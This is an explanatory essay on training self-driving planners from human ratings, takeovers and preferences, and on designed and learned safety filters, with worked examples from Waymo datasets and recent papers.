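Xu, Lin and colleagues, who work at the self-driving company Waymo, therefore asked trained people to judge rare events. In one batch of recordings covering 6.4 million miles, software picked out 0.1 per cent as unusual, and human reviewers kept about 30 per cent of that. The finished dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds, with road works, debris, animals and cyclists losing control. For the rated segments,

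1. a rater finds the earliest moment at which the cameras show the critical event;
2. a program proposes up to 64 paths for the next five seconds, and raters choose three from a varied shortlist, at least one of them good;
3. each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving.

Under these rules, a path with one safety fault, such as a collision, scores 8. A path with one needless brake and one needless lane change also scores 8, although raters may deduct more when a path has several faults. Few passengers would consider these two paths equally bad. The raters' instructions thus contain weights, as an engineer's cost function does. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, also warns that preference labels depend on rater instructions and on how the scenario is framed.

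To score a new plan, a program compares it with the three rated paths. A plan close enough to a rated path gets that path's score s. Beyond that, the score falls quickly:

score = s × 0.1^(x − 1)

where x is the plan's deviation divided by the permitted deviation. At 11 m/s or more, a plan may deviate by 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways after three seconds. If it is 1.2 metres to the side of a path rated 10, it gets 10 × 0.1^0.2, or 6.3. The program takes the best result from the three paths, averages the results at three and five seconds, and raises anything lower to 4. This is the rater feedback score.

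The permitted deviation is large compared with the space a cyclist needs. If a path rated 10 passes the cyclist at 1.5 metres, a plan that passes 0.9 metres closer, at 0.6 metres, can still score 10. The score therefore distinguishes overtaking from waiting better than it distinguishes a considerate pass from a frightening one.

Across 19 planners, Xu, Lin and colleagues found only a mild relation between this score and distance from the recorded path. The table shows four results listed in *DriveMA* (2026).

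| Planner | Rater feedback score (higher is better) | Average displacement error over 5 seconds (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | 7.54 | 2.81 m |
| DiffusionLTF | 7.72 | 2.89 m |
| UniPlan | 7.78 | 2.99 m |
| FROST-Drive | 7.86 | 3.57 m |

Among these four, the planners that scored better with raters followed the recorded path less closely. But the two goals needn't conflict, because the smaller of *DriveMA*'s two planners scored 8.06 and had the lowest displacement error of the planners compared.

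### Training planners on preferences

Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025), in *Poutine*, used the ratings as a reward. They first trained a vision-language model to predict paths from 83 hours of ordinary Japanese driving and 11 hours of Waymo's rare events. They then improved it with 479 rated scenes. For each scene, the model produced eight paths, and the program calculated

advantage = (path's score − average score) / spread of the scores

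Paths with a positive advantage became more likely. For example, if three paths score 9, 6 and 6, the average is 7 and the advantages are about +1.4, −0.7 and −0.7.

This training raised the score on Waymo's hidden test from 7.91 to 7.99, enough for first place in a 2025 competition. The improvement is small, and the planner trained on the measure the competition used for scoring. On the validation scenes, even the recorded drives scored only 8.13, and the planner had reached 8.12 before it learned from any ratings.

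Xu, Lin and colleagues compare this planner with AutoVLA, which used distance from the recorded path as its reward and scored 7.56. They attribute the larger gain from reinforcement learning in *Poutine* mainly to its reward. But the planner was already well ahead of AutoVLA before reinforcement learning, and the two were trained on different data, so the reward probably doesn't explain most of the difference in their final scores.

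By October 2026, *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) had raised the best published score from 8.079 to 8.135 on a scale from 4 to 10. It is hard to say what such a gain would mean on a road, because the test scores each plan without letting the car drive it. A small error in the test therefore never leads the car into a worse situation.

Human ratings are scarce, so Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026), in *VL-DPO*, had a vision-language model choose instead. It looked at camera images and drawings of 12 candidate paths from above, described the risks and picked the best path. This gave 11 comparisons per scene, each between the chosen path and a rejected one. The planner learned from them through direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. For each comparison, the program reduces

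loss = −log σ(β × log(new share of chosen / old share) − β × log(new share of rejected / old share))

The shares are the probabilities that the planner gives each path before and after training, σ is the Bradley-Terry curve, and β sets how far the planner may move from its original behaviour. Before training, the ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With β at 1, doubling the chosen path's share and halving the rejected one's lowers the loss to 0.22.

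The rater feedback score was 11.94 per cent higher than the original planner's, and the displacement error was 10.01 per cent lower. The test used human ratings that were not part of the training, so the automated choices did carry information about human preferences. These choices may still share the faults of the automated judges described earlier.

Raters also apply one standard to everyone. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, aimed to fit planners to different driving styles. They report a score of 93.95 on a programmed benchmark, which can't show whether each passenger got the style they wanted.

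### Learning from takeovers

Companies record the moments when a driver has to take over from a planner, but little of this data is public, so Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) simulated takeovers in *TakeAD*. Their "expert" was a rule-based program with access to the exact position of everything in the simulator. It took over for two seconds when it predicted a collision or when its steering differed too much from the planner's.

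The planner first learned to copy the expert's actions, as in DAgger, and then to prefer each of those actions to the one it would have taken itself. Copying makes the right action more likely, and the comparison also makes the wrong one less likely. After four rounds, the results on 220 routes were as follows.

| | Driving score | Successful routes | Average distance from recorded path |
|---|---|---|---|
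| Before learning from takeovers | 61.8 | 25.4% | 0.87 m |
| After four rounds | 71.4 | 40.8% | 0.91 m |
| Rule-based expert | 96.3 | 83.5% | not reported |

Again, better driving came with a slightly larger distance from the recorded path. In a separate comparison of the two stages, 29.8 per cent of routes were successful with copying alone, 33.2 per cent with preference training alone and 34.9 per cent with both. The last two figures differ by about four routes, so the evidence that both stages are needed is weak.

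Progress stopped after the fourth round, which Liu, Gao and colleagues attribute to the underlying model. The model detects traffic lights but does not explicitly recognise their colour, so it has trouble linking a red light with the need to stop. More takeovers at junctions can do little to fix this, because the planner lacks the colour information that explains them.

The planner also tended to stay still after stopping, so the researchers added a rule that makes the car accelerate for one second if it has not moved for 2.5 seconds and no vehicle is in front. The rule halved the share of routes that ran out of time and raised the driving score from 56.3 to 61.8. But the score for obeying traffic rules and avoiding collisions fell from 0.77 to 0.67, and the share of successful routes hardly changed.

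### Learning when to act alone

Overrides can also teach a car when it needs a person. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, give a machine four levels of autonomy:

- a person performs the action;
- the machine asks for approval before acting;
- the machine acts while a person watches and can override it;
- the machine acts alone.

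The machine chooses an action and a level together to minimise the expected penalty for the task, which includes the person's effort. Suppose each request for approval takes 3 units of effort, while supervision takes 1 unit plus 10 for each override. If the person overrides with probability p, supervision takes 1 + 10p units on average, which is less than asking when p is below 20 per cent. The machine estimates p from earlier overrides in similar situations.

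A program that experimented freely with its own autonomy could be dangerous, so this design requires it to get a person's permission before trying a level that its current limits forbid. In one simulation, a car had to enter the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. Permission to edge out with an oncoming vehicle at one distance did not apply at any other distance. With fewer than 60 human signals, the car chose the best level in almost 90 per cent of situations and learned to pass the obstacle entirely on its own.

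"Best" here means the level with the lowest penalty, given how the person responds. Basich and colleagues' proof assumes that this person is consistent and eventually settles into stable habits, but not that the person is right. If a supervisor misses dangerous manoeuvres, the estimated chance of an override falls, and so does the estimated penalty for acting alone. Even with a perfect supervisor, 60 similar manoeuvres without an override would still be consistent with a true fault rate of about 5 per cent.

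The delay from asking a person for help can also change suddenly. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many traffic lights went dark. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but so many asked at once that answers came late, and some cars stood still in traffic. A system that had learned the typical delay on ordinary days would have badly underestimated the delay during the power cut.

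### Safety filters

A safety filter checks each proposed action and changes it only if it would break a limit. Suppose a car must stay at least 2 metres from an obstacle at distance d, measured in metres. The filter could enforce

approach speed ≤ 0.5 × (d − 2)

in metres per second. At 10 metres, the limit is 4 m/s. If the planner proposes 3 m/s, the filter does nothing, and if it proposes 6 m/s, the filter reduces this to 4. The planner can be a neural network that nobody fully understands, because the filter needs only its output.

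The proof uses the spare distance, d − 2, which shrinks at the approach speed and therefore at a rate of at most half its current size per second. A car that starts with 8 metres to spare has at least 2.9 metres left after two seconds and 1.1 metres after four, and the spare distance never reaches zero. Control engineers call a function used in this way a control barrier function. Like a Lyapunov function, it allows a proof about every later moment using a condition that the controller can check now.

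The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- **Sensing.** If the sensor reads 1 metre too far, the car may stop 1 metre from the obstacle instead of 2. If the sensor misses the obstacle, there is no limit at all.
- **Dynamics.** The approach speed includes the obstacle's own movement. If a cyclist rolls towards the car at 3 m/s from 5 metres away, the limit is 1.5 m/s, so the car would have to reverse. It may be unable to do so if there is another car behind it.
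- **Braking.** At 42 metres, the rule allows 20 m/s, but a car that can slow by only 3 m/s per second would still hit the obstacle at about 12 m/s.

An engineer can fix the braking fault by adding a second limit, √(2 × 3 × (d − 2)), which is the highest speed from which this car can stop in time. At 42 metres this limit is 15.5 m/s, and the filter uses whichever limit is lower. The filter also needs an allowance for delay, since a car at 15 m/s travels 4.5 metres in 0.3 seconds. On ice, the car can't brake at the assumed 3 m/s², so the guarantee fails unless the engineer has designed for the worst grip the car might meet.

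Limits can also accidentally decide a goal that no one has stated. If one filter forbids crossing a solid line and another requires 1.5 metres of clearance from a cyclist, a car in a narrow lane will always wait behind the cyclist. Some people would choose that, but an engineer who set the two limits separately may never have considered it. A strict limit at the edge of the road would prevent the emergency swerve that Xu, Lin and colleagues consider reasonable.

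### Learning what counts as unsafe

Spilling the contents of a bag is harder to express in a formula than distance to an obstacle, although a person can recognise a spill in a photograph. In 2025 Kensuke Nakamura, Lasse Peters and Andrea Bajcsy built a filter to prevent such failures. One neural network learned from labelled observations to tell failures from acceptable states, and another learned to predict how the robot's actions would change its camera images. The filter used both to identify situations where failure would be unavoidable, and intervened before the robot reached them. It helped a real robot arm lift an open bag without spilling the contents, even when a person was steering the arm.

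Here human labels define the limit, so they can cover hazards that no engineer has expressed as an equation. The guarantee is weaker, however, because both networks can be wrong, especially in situations missing from their training data. Junwon Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy addressed this later the same year by treating highly uncertain predictions as potentially unsafe. Such a filter may stop the robot in harmless but unfamiliar surroundings, and it can still miss a hazard if a wrong prediction has low uncertainty.

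### How far designed limits reach

An engineer can read a designed limit, work out when it fails and test it before the car drives in traffic. The limit applies however much training changes the planner's behaviour, and nobody has to demonstrate a crash or wait for one to label. Human feedback does not provide these advantages, so there is a strong case for designed limits over learned preferences when preventing severe harms, such as driving into a stationary object, that depend on a few measurable quantities.

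Safety limits cover only hazards that someone has defined and that sensors can detect. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, call the area beyond a machine's preset rules a "rule blind zone", where the machine must rely on human judgment. On the road, however, that judgment may come too late. Ratings and takeovers can prepare a planner for more situations in advance, but only ones similar to those people have already judged.

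Deployment data suggest that a complete system can nevertheless drive well on the roads its developers have chosen. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that its cars had driven 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They estimated 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. The estimate is the company's own. Because it covers the whole system, it can't show how much of the reduction is due to the filters, the training or the choice of roads.

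A good average can also hide a specific fault. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, some after a software update meant to correct the problem. Waymo recalled the software that December. A limit works only if the software recognises that it applies, even when traffic law defines the hazard precisely and the bus's flashing lights are easy to see.
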